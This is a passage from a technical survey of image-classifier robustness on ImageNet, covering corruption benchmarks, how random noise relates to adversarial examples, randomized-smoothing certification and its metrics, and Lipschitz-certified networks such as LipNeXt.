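| Gaussian noise, tested network | 30% | 40% | 55% | 75% | 90% | 290% |
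| Gaussian noise, AlexNet | 60% | 70% | 85% | 90% | 95% | 400% |
| Brightness, tested network | 25% | 26% | 28% | 32% | 39% | 150% |
| Brightness, AlexNet | 46% | 50% | 58% | 68% | 78% | 300% |

The corruption errors are 290/400 = 72.5% and 150/300 = 50%, so the mCE is 61.25%. The network's average error rate is 44%, so the mCE is not the share of images it misclassifies.

An ordinary ResNet-50 had an mCE of 76.7%, with corruption errors of 80% for Gaussian noise, 82% for shot noise and 83% for impulse noise. Much of its advantage over AlexNet came from its higher accuracy on clean images. When Hendrycks and Dietterich compared only the increase in error over clean images, ResNet-50 scored 105%, slightly worse than AlexNet. The best network in their comparison, a ResNeXt-101, had an mCE of 62.2%. These scores are from 2019 and don't show how current networks perform. By 2020, Rusak and colleagues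 already pointed to large gains from more training data and larger networks.

Scores from different papers may also come from different image files. The published ImageNet-C images are lightly compressed JPEGs, but some researchers apply the corruptions themselves and skip the compression. In *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise*, Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019) tested an Inception v3 network trained on Gaussian noise. At the highest severity of Gaussian noise, it was 57% accurate on uncompressed images and 10% on the published files, though people can hardly see the difference. *CEB Improves Model Robustness* (2020) also cautions that papers have used slightly different procedures for ImageNet-C.

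### Adversarial, natural and system noise

Some researchers use "noise" for any unwanted change to an image. *RobustART* (Tang, Gong and colleagues, 2021), a benchmark of network designs and training methods on ImageNet, divides this noise into three types.

**Adversarial noise** comes from an attack on a particular network. **Natural noise** includes the ImageNet-C corruptions and three related image sets. **System noise** comes from differences in how software prepares an image, such as how it decodes or resizes it. Tang and colleagues measure system noise with ImageNet-S, which covers ten such operations.

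They trained 49 network designs with the same settings and ranked them on each type. The top five were:

| Rank | AutoAttack, ℓ∞ | ImageNet-C | ImageNet-S |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | ViTAE-S | ResNeXt-101 | EfficientNet-B4 |
| 2 | ViT-B/32 | WideResNet-101 | DenseNet-201 |
| 3 | DeiT-B | ResNet-152 | ResNeXt-50 |
| 4 | ViT-B/16 | ResNet-101 | ResNeXt-101 |
| 5 | ViTAE-T | RepVGG-B3 | ResNet-152 |

No network ranked in the top five on both AutoAttack and ImageNet-C. Among networks of similar size, transformers did best under attack, and convolutional networks, which scan an image with small filters, did best on natural and system noise. A ranking on ImageNet-C is therefore a poor substitute for a ranking under attack, at least when the networks differ in design.

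### Why random noise misses the nearest error

Suppose the boundary between the true class and a wrong class is flat near an image, and the shortest ℓ2 distance to it is r. Gaussian noise moves the image in all 150,528 dimensions at once, but only movement straight towards the boundary brings the image closer to it. Movement in that one direction is a random number with standard deviation σ. The noise therefore carries the image across the boundary with probability

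Φ(−r/σ),

where Φ(t) is the probability that a standard normal variable is less than t.

If the network misclassifies 1% of noisy copies at σ = 0.1, then r/σ = 2.33, because Φ(−2.33) = 0.01. The boundary is therefore 0.23 away. The noise itself has a length of about

σ × √150,528 ≈ 0.1 × 388 ≈ 39,

which is about 170 times the distance to the boundary. Nearly all of that length runs parallel to the boundary and has no effect on the answer. An attacker who knows the right direction can put the whole change into it. If that direction involves all pixel values equally, each one has to move by only 0.0006, or 0.15/255, which is far below the usual ℓ∞ budget of 4/255.

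The next table applies the formula to the five severities of Gaussian noise in ImageNet-C, with the boundary still at 0.23. The noise lengths don't account for clipping, which shortens the noise when it would push pixel values below 0 or above 1.

| Severity | σ | Length of the noise | Noisy copies across the boundary |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.08 | 31 | 0.2% |
| 2 | 0.12 | 47 | 2.6% |
| 3 | 0.18 | 70 | 9.8% |
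| 4 | 0.26 | 101 | 18.5% |
| 5 | 0.38 | 147 | 27.0% |

Even the mildest noise has an L2 norm five times the maximum that the 4/255 budget allows (6.1), yet it causes an error in only two of every thousand tries.

Real boundaries are not perfectly flat, but Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard (2016) proved in *Robustness of classifiers* that a similar result holds if the boundaries curve only slightly. For an image with d pixel values, the distance it has to move in a random direction before its label changes is typically about √d times the distance to the nearest boundary, or about 388 times for a standard ImageNet input.

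They also studied a mixture of random and chosen changes, in which the attacker receives a random set of m directions and may combine them in the most harmful way. The required distance is about √(d/m) times the distance to the nearest boundary. This factor is 123 with ten directions and only 10 with 1% of all directions. An attacker who controls only a small part of the noise can therefore make it much more harmful.

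Fawzi and colleagues tested the formula on two ImageNet networks, VGG-F and VGG-19, using 1,000 images and values of m from d down to d/100. The average distances were within 4% of the prediction. This is strong evidence for that range, but purely random noise corresponds to m = 1, where the proof requires much flatter boundaries. The boundary's radius of curvature must be at least 5,000 times the distance to it for m = d/1,000, and at least 750,000 times for m = 1. Rough estimates from two-dimensional slices met the condition for m = d/1,000. The formula may still hold for boundaries that curve more, but the proof does not cover them. *Robustness of classifiers to uniform ℓp and Gaussian noise* (Fawzi and Fawzi, 2018) extended the theory to other kinds of noise, and the theory again predicted the behaviour of deep networks well.

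### Do adversarial examples follow from errors in noise?

Ford and colleagues argue that adversarial examples and errors on noisy images are two signs of the same weakness. On their account, a network's errors on noisy images imply that other errors lie close to the original image, so adversarial examples need no special explanation.

Their ImageNet evidence comes from Inception v3 models trained with and without Gaussian noise. For each image, they found the σ at which the model misclassified 1% of noisy copies, then used PGD to look for the nearest error, at distance r. For most images, r was close to 2.33σ, the value expected if the decision boundary were flat.

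At σ = 0.08, the network labelled 0.1% of the noisy copies of a panda photograph "miniature poodle". If the boundary with that class were flat, this rate would put it 0.246 from the photograph, and a targeted attack found an error at a roughly similar distance, 0.189. But an untargeted attack found an image only 0.024 away that the network labelled "indri", a kind of lemur. If that boundary were flat too, the same noise would cross it about 38% of the time. The noise error rate for one wrong class can therefore be a poor guide to the distance to another.

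A stronger attack than PGD might also find closer errors for many images, and the flat-boundary formula would then fit less well.

The second argument is a theorem, the Gaussian isoperimetric inequality, which holds for errors arranged in any shape. If a network misclassifies a share μ of noisy copies, with μ below one half, then at least half of those copies lie within a distance of

−σ × Φ⁻¹(μ)

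from an error. With σ = 0.1 and μ = 1%, the distance is again 0.23. For half of the copies to be more than 0.5 away from every error, the network could misclassify at most about one copy in 3.5 million.

But the theorem is about the noisy copies, while adversarial robustness is normally about the original image. At σ = 0.1, nearly all the copies are about 39 away from the original, so a network could in principle make all its errors at that distance and none near the original. Ford and colleagues therefore need their experiments as well as the theorem to support the claim about ordinary adversarial examples.

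The theorem also gives only a maximum distance, so a network with a low error rate in noise can be robust but isn't guaranteed to be.

### Training on noise improves robustness only a little

If errors under random noise and adversarial errors were as closely linked as Ford and colleagues suggest, making a network much more resistant to noise should also move its errors much further from the original images. Rusak and colleagues provide data to test this on ImageNet. They trained ResNet-50 networks in two ways, each time keeping half of the training images unaltered.

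- **Gaussian training** added noise with σ = 0.5.
- **Adversarial noise training** used a second, small network to learn which distribution of noise fooled the classifier most. The noise was still random, and every pixel value received it independently, so it could not form a pattern suited to one image.

The experiment measured resistance to noise by increasing the strength of a random noise pattern for each test image until the classifier made a mistake. It also tested PGD and another white-box attack with very small budgets. The ℓ∞ budget was 0.001, about a sixteenth of 4/255.

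In the table, "noise accuracy" is average top-1 accuracy on the three ImageNet-C noises. It is calculated from the averages with and without those noises, so rounding may shift it by about half a percentage point.

| Training | Clean accuracy | Noise accuracy | Median Gaussian noise length that causes an error | Accuracy at ℓ2 0.12 | Accuracy at ℓ∞ 0.001 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 75.2% | 26.8% | 39.0 | 41.1% | 18.1% |
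| Gaussian noise | 75.3% | 58.6% | 74.8 | 49.0% | 28.1% |
| Adversarial noise | 75.7% | 64.7% | 136.7 | 50.1% | 28.6% |
| Adversarial training | 60.5% | 17.5% | – | 58.1% | 58.5% |

Training on noise made the networks somewhat more robust to attacks, as Ford and colleagues predicted. But accuracy under an ℓ∞ attack of size 0.001 rose by only about 10 points, while accuracy under noise rose by 32 to 38. Of the four networks, the adversarially trained one had the lowest accuracy under noise and by far the highest under the ℓ∞ attack.

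The √d rule estimates the median distance to the nearest error by dividing the median noise length by 388. For the ordinary network, this gives 0.10, which fits the attack result, since fewer than half of the images were still classified correctly at 0.12. For the network trained on adversarial noise, it gives 0.35, but the attack caused errors on half of the images at 0.12, so the median distance can be no more than about 0.12. The rule is approximate, but a better attack would only find closer errors and widen the gap between the rule's estimate and the attack result. Noise training seems to have removed many of the errors that random changes hit while leaving others very close to the image.

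Training on noise can even fail to protect against weaker noise, so a good score at one value of σ does not guarantee a good score at a smaller one. Kireev, Andriushchenko and Flammarion (2021), in *On the Effectiveness of Adversarial Training Against Common Corruptions*, trained a CIFAR-10 network entirely on images with Gaussian noise of σ = 0.05. Its loss was lowest for noise just below that level and higher for both weaker and stronger noise. In high dimensions, Gaussian noise with a given σ almost always has nearly the same length, so the network had learned to handle mainly changes of that length. Including unaltered images in the training data largely solved the problem.

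### Does training against attacks help with noise?

Adversarial training often makes ImageNet networks worse on common corruptions. The adversarially trained ResNet-50 in the table had an average top-1 accuracy of 29.1% over all 15 ImageNet-C corruptions, compared with 39.2% for the ordinary one. For ResNet-152, adversarial training reduced the average from 45.0% to 35.0%. Most of that loss came from blur, weather and digital distortions. On the three noises, the drop works out to only about two points, from 33% to 31%. Rusak and colleagues found that fog and changes in contrast were especially harmful.

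Kireev and colleagues think the attack budget usually used in adversarial training is too large for improving accuracy on corrupted images. They trained ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-10 with different ℓ∞ budgets and measured accuracy over all 15 corruptions. Accuracy was 74.5% with ordinary training, 82.7% with a budget of 1/255, and 73.8% with the usual 8/255. A large budget lowers clean accuracy so much that accuracy on corrupted images also falls.

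The benefit was much smaller on photographs of normal ImageNet size. Kireev and colleagues used ImageNet-100, which has 100 of the 1,000 classes, because searching for the best budget on the full set would have taken too much computation.

| Training on ImageNet-100 | Clean accuracy | Accuracy on corrupted images |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 86.6% | 47.5% |
| Adversarial, ℓ∞ | 86.5% | 47.7% |
| Adversarial, ℓ2 | 86.3% | 48.4% |
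| Gaussian noise on all images | 86.4% | 46.7% |
| Gaussian noise on half of the images | 83.8% | 55.2% |

Even with the best budget, adversarial training added less than one point. The last two rows have an advantage because Gaussian noise is one of the test corruptions. The network's design may also matter, since Tang and colleagues found that adversarial training helped transformers against adversarial, natural and system noise. The ImageNet evidence does not support a general rule that training against attacks makes a network more accurate under noise.

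### Noise as a quick check on a defence

Ford and colleagues recommend that developers of defences also report accuracy on noisy and corrupted images. This test uses no gradients, so gradient masking cannot distort it, and it takes much less computation than a strong attack. They tested several ImageNet defences that Athalye and colleagues, among others, had already broken, including JPEG compression and random resizing. None improved accuracy in Gaussian noise.

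The check would wrongly reject the adversarially trained ResNet-50 of Rusak and colleagues, whose accuracy under noise was nine points below the ordinary network's. It could also pass a defence that does not work. Adversarial logit pairing failed under longer attacks, but when Hendrycks and Dietterich tested it on Tiny ImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet, it made the network's predictions change 41% less often across sequences of pictures with small everyday alterations. A poor noise score is therefore a good reason to run stronger attacks, which are still needed when the score is high.

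### Between the average and the worst case

Several experiments fall between random noise and a full attack. *Benchmark Generation Framework with Customizable Distortions for Image Classifier Robustness* (Sarkar, Ramesh Babu and colleagues, 2023) uses a search program that adds simple distortions, such as Gaussian noise or blur, only to the parts of an image where they do the most harm. The table compares the paper's result with those of Rusak and colleagues for an ordinary ResNet-50.

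| What the attacker chooses | Typical ℓ2 size that causes an error |
|---|---|
| Nothing (Gaussian noise) | 39.0 (median) |
| The distribution of the noise | 16.2 (median) |
| The places to distort | 2.48 (average) |
| Every pixel value | below 0.12 (median) |

The third row comes from 1,000 ImageNet images in a different set-up, so it can be compared with the other rows only in rough scale. Each additional choice makes the harmful change much smaller.

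Rice, Bair and colleagues (2021), in *Robustness between the worst and average case*, argue that testers should report a score from this middle range as well as the two extremes. A power mean is one way to construct such a scale. If L is the loss under a random perturbation, the score is

(average of L^q)^(1/q).

With q = 1, this score is the average loss, and as q grows it approaches the largest loss. Suppose 99 of 100 perturbations give a loss of 0.1 and one gives a loss of 5. The score is 0.15 for q = 1 and 3.15 for q = 10.

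Another option is to measure the share of perturbations within the budget that cause an error. An image passes if this share is below a chosen tolerance, such as 1%. In *Probabilistically Robust Learning*, Robey, Chamon and colleagues (2022) use the term probabilistic robustness for robustness to most rather than all perturbations. They argue that training for the worst case is often too cautious and reduces ordinary accuracy too much. Their training method also takes considerably less computation than adversarial training. They tested it on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and SVHN (photographs of house numbers), whose images are much smaller than ImageNet's.

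Testers can estimate the share of random perturbations that cause errors by drawing a sample and counting the errors. If 1,000 draws produce no error, the true share is below about 0.3% with 95% confidence. Showing that it is below one in a million would take about three million error-free draws for each image.

On ImageNet, even that would reveal little about attacks. If the flat boundary is again at a distance of 0.23 and every pixel change is drawn at random between −4/255 and 4/255, movement towards the boundary has a standard deviation of at most 0.0091. The boundary is then at least 25 standard deviations away, and fewer than one perturbation in 10^140 would cross it. The image would pass at any tolerance that sampling could check, although an attacker might need to change each pixel value by only 0.15/255. The share of harmful perturbations is a reasonable measure of the risk from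 accidental changes, but at this image size it gives almost no information about the risk from deliberate ones.

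## How much robustness can be proved on ImageNet?

Researchers can prove that a classifier's top-1 answer stays correct under any ℓ2 change of up to 0.5 on more than half of the ImageNet images they test. The proved share falls quickly as the allowed change grows, and none of the proofs described here reaches the usual ℓ∞ limit of 4/255. Most use randomized smoothing, which replaces a network's single answer with a majority vote over noisy copies of the image.

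High accuracy under random noise makes a network's majority vote over noisy copies of an image robust, and a theorem gives the distance within which the vote cannot change. It does not make the network itself robust, as the previous section explained.

### From votes to a radius

Let f be any classifier, called the base classifier. The smoothed classifier g returns the class that f is most likely to choose for the image x plus Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ. Write pA for the probability of that class and pB for the probability of the runner-up. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter proved in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* that g gives the same answer after every change with an ℓ2 length below

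R = (σ/2) × (Φ⁻¹(pA) − Φ⁻¹(pB)).

Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations, so Φ⁻¹(0.5) = 0 and Φ⁻¹(0.99) = 2.33. If σ = 0.5, pA = 0.99 and pB = 0.01, then

R = 0.25 × (2.33 + 2.33) ≈ 1.16.

The proof looks for the base classifier that would lose votes fastest. With only two classes, it runs as follows.

1. An attacker moves the image by a distance d. The noisy copies now scatter around the new position, and g keeps its answer if class A still gets more than half of the votes.
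2. The only known fact about f is that class A had a share of at least pA before the move. Many different classifiers fit that fact.
3. The Neyman-Pearson lemma, a standard result in statistics, identifies the worst of them. Its boundary is flat and at right angles to the direction of the move.
4. For that classifier, the share of class A falls to Φ(Φ⁻¹(pA) − d/σ). This stays above one half as long as d is less than σ × Φ⁻¹(pA).

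With more classes, the runner-up can also gain votes, up to a share of Φ(Φ⁻¹(pB) + d/σ). The radius R is the distance at which the two shares could meet. In the example, a change of length 0.8 can lower class A's share from 99% to 77% at worst and raise the runner-up's to 23% at most.

The previous section used the same formula for a flat boundary to estimate how far away a network's nearest error might be. For the vote, a flat boundary is the worst case, so the estimate becomes a guarantee. This guarantee doesn't cover the base network, which may misclassify an image only 0.02 away even when the vote's prediction provably stays the same out to a distance of 1.16.

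The theorem holds for any base classifier f, including a network of any size or one that makes random choices. It is also tight, because for any change longer than R, some base classifier with the same pA and pB would give a different vote. Proving a larger radius therefore requires knowing more about f than pA and pB.

### The certification procedure

Nobody can calculate pA exactly for a large network, so Cohen and colleagues estimate it by sampling.

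1. **Choose the class.** Run the base network on 100 noisy copies of the image and pick the class with the most votes.
2. **Count the votes.** Run it on 100,000 new copies and count the votes for that class. Using the first 100 again would bias the count upwards, because the class was picked for doing well on them.
3. **Bound the probability.** Calculate a lower bound on pA that holds with 99.9% confidence. Without this step, the radius would be only an estimate.
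4. **Certify or abstain.** If the lower bound is above one half, treat all other classes as a single rival with pB = 1 − pA and return the class with the radius σ × Φ⁻¹(pA). Otherwise, abstain.

In the example, a lower bound of 0.99 requires about 99,100 of the 100,000 votes to be for the class. For each image, the procedure has at most a 0.1% chance of returning a radius within which the vote can change.

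Combining the other classes in step 4 is simple but can waste information. *Bridging the Theoretical Gap in Randomized Smoothing* (2025) points out that the one-class formula gives no radius when pA is one half or less, whereas the two-class formula may still give one. For example, with σ = 0.5 and bounds of pA = 0.45 and pB = 0.10, the two-class radius is 0.29. With 1,000 ImageNet classes and heavy noise, votes can easily be this scattered.

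Sampling also limits the radius. Even if all n copies vote for the same class, the best lower bound on pA is 0.001^(1/n), which is always below 1. The table gives the largest radius that each number of copies can certify.

| Noisy copies, all unanimous | Lower bound on pA | Largest radius | With σ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.933 | 1.50σ | 0.75 |
| 1,000 | 0.9931 | 2.46σ | 1.23 |
| 10,000 | 0.99931 | 3.20σ | 1.60 |
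| 100,000 | 0.999931 | 3.81σ | 1.91 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.9999931 | 4.35σ | 2.17 |

At the end of the table, ten times as much computation adds only about half a σ to the size of the change that can be certified. To certify larger changes, developers have to raise σ, and the base network then has to recognise much noisier pictures.

Certifying one ImageNet image with a ResNet-50 took Cohen and colleagues 110 seconds on one graphics processor. At that speed, 500 images take about 15 hours and the full validation set about 64 days, so smoothing papers usually test small subsets.

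Classifying an image without certifying it is much faster. With 100 noisy copies, a prediction took 0.15 seconds, and the smoothed network with σ = 0.25 had a top-1 accuracy of 65%. The classifier abstains when the two leading classes are too close to separate, which happened on 12% of images with 100 copies, 4% with 1,000 and 1% with 10,000. Even within the certified radius, an attacker can choose a change that brings the top two classes almost level, so the classifier often abstains instead of giving the right answer.

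### Certified accuracy and the average certified radius

Certified accuracy at radius r is the share of test images that the procedure classifies correctly with a certified radius of at least r. Wrong answers and abstentions count as failures. The average certified radius (ACR) is the mean certified radius over all test images, counting each failure as zero.

Suppose the procedure certifies three of four images, with radii 0.2, 0.6 and 1.4, and abstains on the fourth. Certified accuracy is 50% at radius 0.5 and 25% at radius 1. The ACR is (0.2 + 0.6 + 1.4 + 0)/4 = 0.55, which is also the area under the curve of certified accuracy against radius.

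Many researchers have used the ACR to rank training methods. Sun, Mao and colleagues (2024), in *Average Certified Radius is a Poor Metric for Randomized Smoothing*, surveyed 13 conference papers from 2020 to 2024. Ten of them customised the base network and claimed the best result so far, and seven of those ten based the claim on the ACR alone.

The main objection to the ACR is that it rewards improvement on easy images far more than on hard ones. Raising pA from 0.99 to 0.999 increases the radius from 2.3σ to 3.1σ. Raising pA from 0 to 0.76 adds about as much, even though it turns a wrong answer into a correct and fairly secure one. Raising pA from 0.1 to 0.4 adds nothing, because the procedure still abstains.

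Another objection is that the ranking can depend on the number of samples. Sun and colleagues compare two classifiers on a balanced two-class problem with σ = 1. One always gives the same answer, so it is right on half of the images with complete certainty. The other has pA = 0.9 for the correct class on every image.

| Noisy copies | ACR, constant answer | ACR, pA = 0.9 on every image |
|---|---|---|
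| 50 | 0.565 | 0.544 |
| 100 | 0.750 | 0.756 |
| 200 | 0.913 | 0.909 |

The order changes twice, and beyond 200 copies the constant classifier stays ahead, although it learned nothing about the images. Sun and colleagues also prove that a constant classifier can reach an arbitrarily large ACR if the tester draws enough samples.

This theorem matters little on ImageNet. A constant classifier is right on one image in 1,000, so with 100,000 noisy copies of each image and σ = 0.5, its ACR is at most 0.0019. No computer could draw enough noisy copies to bring that ACR near the scores of real models.

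The bias towards easy images also appears on ImageNet, but its effect is milder. The table gives certified accuracy at σ = 0.5 for networks trained in five ways. Gaussian training adds random noise to the images. SmoothAdv also attacks the noisy images during training, Consistency penalises changes in the answer between noisy copies of an image, and SmoothMix adjusts the confidence of the vote.

| Training | ACR | Radius 0 | Radius 0.5 | Radius 1 | Radius 1.5 |
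|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian | 0.733 | 57.2% | 45.8% | 37.2% | 28.6% |
| SmoothAdv | 0.824 | 53.6% | 49.4% | 43.3% | 36.8% |
| Consistency | 0.822 | 55.0% | 50.2% | 44.0% | 34.8% |
| SmoothMix | 0.846 | 54.6% | 50.0% | 43.4% | 37.8% |
| Sun and colleagues | 0.842 | 55.5% | 48.6% | 43.8% | 37.6% |

Sun and colleagues designed the method in the last row to exploit the ACR. It drops hard images during training, shows the network easy images more often, and searches for harmful noise of the same length as the random noise. It achieved 96.5% of the best earlier method's gain in ACR over Gaussian training.

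All four methods lose a few points at radius 0, where more of the hard images count, and gain at every larger radius in the table. A higher ACR here therefore reflects a real improvement at most radii, and Sun and colleagues accept that the field has made progress. But ACR does not show the loss at radius 0. It is also a poor guide for choosing σ. Raising σ from 0.25 to 1 lifted the ACR of Gaussian training from 0.476 to 0.875, while its accuracy at radius 0 fell from 66.7% to 43.6%.

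They recommend reporting the best certified accuracy at each radius over all values of σ. If the number of samples varies between tests, they suggest publishing the whole distribution of pA, since a model with higher values throughout has larger radii at any sample size.

### ImageNet results with smoothing

*Certified Robustness to Adversarial Examples with Differential Privacy* (Lecuyer, Atlidakis et al., 2018) gave the first ImageNet certificates. Differential privacy is a way to publish results from a database while hiding individual records. It adds enough randomness that changing one record can barely affect the distribution of results. The paper treats an image's pixels as the records, so a small change to the image can barely affect the network's average output.

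They placed a small noisy network in front of an Inception v3 and averaged the class scores over many runs. A few hundred runs per image were enough to keep a large share of the certificates. The original network had a top-1 accuracy of 77.5%. A version with mild noise had a top-1 accuracy of 68.3% and a certified accuracy of 59% for ℓ2 changes below 0.09. A version with stronger noise had a top-1 accuracy of 57.7% and a certified accuracy of 40% for ℓ2 changes up to 0.2.

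The later theorem, by Cohen and colleagues, gives much larger radii from the same probabilities. With σ = 0.5 and probabilities of 0.99 and 0.01, it gives a certified radius of about 1.16, compared with about 0.28 from the privacy argument.

Cohen and colleagues trained ResNet-50 networks on images with Gaussian noise and certified 500 ImageNet images, using 100,000 noisy copies of each. The next table compares their results with those of SmoothAdv, which Salman and colleagues introduced the same year. The SmoothAdv figures come from tests by Sun and colleagues, who also used 100,000 copies per image. The second column gives the largest ℓ∞ change that the ℓ2 certificate covers for a 224 by 224 image.

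| ℓ2 radius | Guaranteed ℓ∞ radius | σ | Gaussian training | SmoothAdv |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.33/255 | 0.25 | 49% | 55.5% |
| 1 | 0.66/255 | 0.5 | 37% | 43.3% |
| 2 | 1.3/255 | 1 | 19% | 26.9% |
| 3 | 2.0/255 | 1 | 12% | 19.7% |

Cohen and colleagues list σ = 0.5 for radius 2, which must be a mistake, because the largest radius that can be certified with that σ and 100,000 copies is 1.91. Sun and colleagues give 19.4% for σ = 1, which fits the published figure.

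The 49% has a margin of error of about four percentage points because it was measured on only 500 images. The smoothed networks classified 67% of unaltered images correctly at σ = 0.25, 57% at σ = 0.5 and 44% at σ = 1. Certifying changes of length 3 requires σ = 1, so a developer who wants that guarantee has to accept wrong answers or abstentions on more than half of unaltered images.

Most of this loss occurs because the network has to recognise very noisy pictures. One remedy is to clean each noisy copy before classifying it. Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues (2022) did this with a publicly available diffusion model, a type of image generator that learns to remove noise. They then classified the cleaned copies with BEiT-large, an ordinary classifier with a top-1 accuracy of 88.6%, without training either model further. The diffusion model and the classifier together count as the base classifier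 f, so the theorem applies to their combined answer. They reported a certified accuracy of 71% at an ℓ2 radius of 0.5.

More elaborate denoising does not automatically help. *Adaptive Diffusion Denoised Smoothing* (2025) tested the same pair of models with further denoising steps that add randomness, which lowered clean accuracy. Taking five votes instead of one raised certified accuracy at radius 0 but reduced clean accuracy further. Extra votes make the answer more reliable on images the classifier usually gets right, the same advantage for easy images that Sun and colleagues criticise.

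### Discarding noisy copies can invalidate the proof

Some systems count votes only from noisy copies that pass a filter, such as those the network classifies with high confidence. Filtering can make the vote look more decisive than it is. In *The Geometry of Randomized Smoothing on Feasible Sets*, Khilji, Furutanpey and Dustdar (2026) prove that the usual formula may then certify a radius that is too large.

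Suppose a filter discards 90,000 of 100,000 copies, and one class gets 9,000 of the remaining 10,000 votes. Its share of the surviving votes is 0.9, but the proof concerns the probability that a copy both survives and gets that label, which is only 0.09. Using 0.9 in the formula ignores the fact that the number of surviving copies can also change when the attacker moves the image.

Khilji and colleagues give an exact example in which the image is a single number and σ = 1. Noisy copies below −1 get label 0, copies above 1 get label 1, and the filter discards the rest. For an image at −0.1, label 0 gets 57.6% of the votes among the remaining copies, and the usual formula gives a radius of 0.19. This is too large, because the majority label changes at 0, which is 0.1 away. The formula gives exactly 0.1 when the probabilities are taken over all copies, including discarded ones (0.184 for label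 0 and 0.136 for label 1).

Their results cover three situations:

- If nothing is known about the filter, shares of the surviving votes cannot guarantee any positive radius.
- Counting discarded copies in the total gives a valid radius for every fixed filter. This requires no additional runs of the network.
- Using the surviving shares is safe if the filter keeps a convex region, meaning one that contains the whole straight line between any two of its points.

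For some filters that keep a non-convex region, proving a limit on the spread of the surviving copies can give a larger valid radius than counting the discarded ones. Khilji and colleagues showed this on CIFAR-10.2, a set of small photographs. They also tested a published confidence filter and found that labels changed within the radii given by the incorrect formula.

Cohen and colleagues' procedure avoids this problem because it counts every noisy copy. Denoising also avoids the problem, because it alters each copy but discards none.

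### Proofs without sampling

Randomized smoothing always leaves a small chance of a false certificate, however many copies the tester draws. Other methods give certain proofs by analysing the network itself, some by tracking the possible range of every internal value from layer to layer. In 2019, Cohen and colleagues found that none of these other methods was feasible for a network large enough for ImageNet. The methods still need too much computing time and memory to be practical for complex models.

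Lipschitz bounds have scaled better. A network has a Lipschitz constant of at most K if changing the input by an ℓ2 distance d changes the list of logits by an ℓ2 distance of at most K × d. The gap between two logits can then shrink by at most √2 × K × d, so the answer cannot change within a radius of

margin / (√2 × K).

The golden retriever image in the first section had a margin of 1.5. If the network had K = 1, the certified radius would be 1.5/1.41, or 1.06, and computing it would take one run of the network.

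Finding a small K is difficult. Multiplying the layers' constants gives a valid but often very loose bound. If each of 50 layers can stretch distances by a factor of up to 1.2, the product is about 9,100, and a margin of 1.5 certifies a radius of only 0.0001. Researchers therefore build networks whose layers do not stretch distances at all. For example, a layer can multiply its input by an orthogonal matrix, which rotates or reflects a vector without changing its length.

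Hu, Hu and Fredrikson (2026), in *LipNeXt*, scaled this approach to two billion parameters. Their network repeats a block with these main steps:

1. It mixes the channels (the separate values stored at each position in the image) with an orthogonal matrix.
2. It shifts some channels by one position up, down, left or right, and then reverses the first mixing.
3. It applies another orthogonal matrix and takes the absolute value of some of the results.

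No step may increase the distance between two inputs. Convolution, the usual way to combine neighbouring positions, generally does not meet this requirement. Hu and colleagues prove that a convolution within a single channel preserves all distances only if it is a shift, possibly with the sign reversed. Their proof assumes that values shifted off one edge reappear at the opposite edge.

The main obstacle to larger networks had been the computation needed to keep the matrices orthogonal during training. Earlier methods recalculated the matrices from other parameters, or estimated and penalised the network's Lipschitz constant. Hu and colleagues adjust each matrix by a small rotation, approximated with a few multiplications, and correct the accumulated error once per epoch.

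The table gives their ImageNet comparison. LiResNet, which another team led by Hu introduced in 2023, and BRONet, from 2025, are earlier networks with Lipschitz certificates. The LipNeXt figures for the two radii come from separately trained models. "Generated images" means that the training data included pictures from a diffusion model.

| Network | Parameters | Generated images | Clean / certified at ℓ2 36/255 | Clean / certified at ℓ2 1 |
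|---|---|---|---|---|
| LiResNet | 51 million | No | 45.6% / 35.0% | 18.8% / 14.2% |
| LiResNet++ | 83 million | Yes | 49.0% / 38.3% | – |
| BRONet | 86 million | No | 49.3% / 37.6% | – |
| BRONet | 86 million | Yes | 52.3% / 40.7% | – |
| LipNeXt | 1 billion | No | 55.9% / 40.3% | 40.2% / 21.1% |
| LipNeXt | 2 billion | No | 57.0% / 41.2% | 41.0% / 22.4% |

Hu and colleagues put the improvement at 8 points at radius 1 and 3 points at radius 36/255 (about 0.14). At the smaller radius, however, their largest network is only 0.5 points ahead of the BRONet trained with generated images, and that BRONet has less than a twentieth as many parameters. LipNeXt might gain from generated images too, as it did on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100.

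Larger models reach higher certified accuracy. In tests on 400 of the ImageNet classes, making a 32-layer LipNeXt four times as wide raised certified accuracy at radius 1 from 22.9% to 30.0%. Adding layers helped less. At a fixed width, doubling the depth from 32 to 64 layers added 0.7 points, and doubling it again to 128 added nothing.

Randomized smoothing still certifies many more images at the same radius. At an ℓ2 radius of 1, the two-billion-parameter LipNeXt reaches 22.4% certified accuracy. With smoothing, the ResNet-50 of Cohen and colleagues reached 37% in 2019, and SmoothAdv reaches 43.3%. However, LipNeXt's certificates have no sampling error and need one run per image instead of 100,000. Hu and colleagues argue that even a 0.1% rate of false certificates is unacceptable in security-critical systems. That concern seems exaggerated for benchmark scores, because at most 0.5 false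 certificates are expected on 500 images, but it matters more for a system that certifies millions.

### Certified and attacked scores are not directly comparable

The top model on RobustBench has 62.12% accuracy under AutoAttack at ℓ∞ 4/255, and diffusion denoising has 71% certified accuracy at ℓ2 radius 0.5. The second figure covers much smaller changes, since an ℓ2 certificate of 0.5 guarantees an ℓ∞ radius of only 0.33/255. Covering ℓ∞ 4/255 would require an ℓ2 radius of 6.1. To certify that radius with 100,000 noisy copies of each image, smoothing would need σ of at least 1.6, four times the strongest Gaussian noise in ImageNet-C. Even at σ = 1, the best method tested by Sun and colleagues had a certified accuracy of only 17.0% at radius 3.5.

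A guarantee for ℓ∞ changes likewise gives only a limited guarantee for ℓ2 changes. A network that withstood every ℓ∞ change of up to 4/255 would have a guaranteed ℓ2 radius of only 4/255, or about 0.016, because an ℓ2 change can fall entirely on a single pixel value.

In the AutoAttack tests described earlier, an adversarially trained network kept 28.3% accuracy at an ℓ2 radius of 3, while SmoothAdv has 19.7% certified accuracy at the same radius. Although the norm and budget match, the 8.6-point difference does not show how much robustness the certificate misses, because the scores belong to different classifiers.

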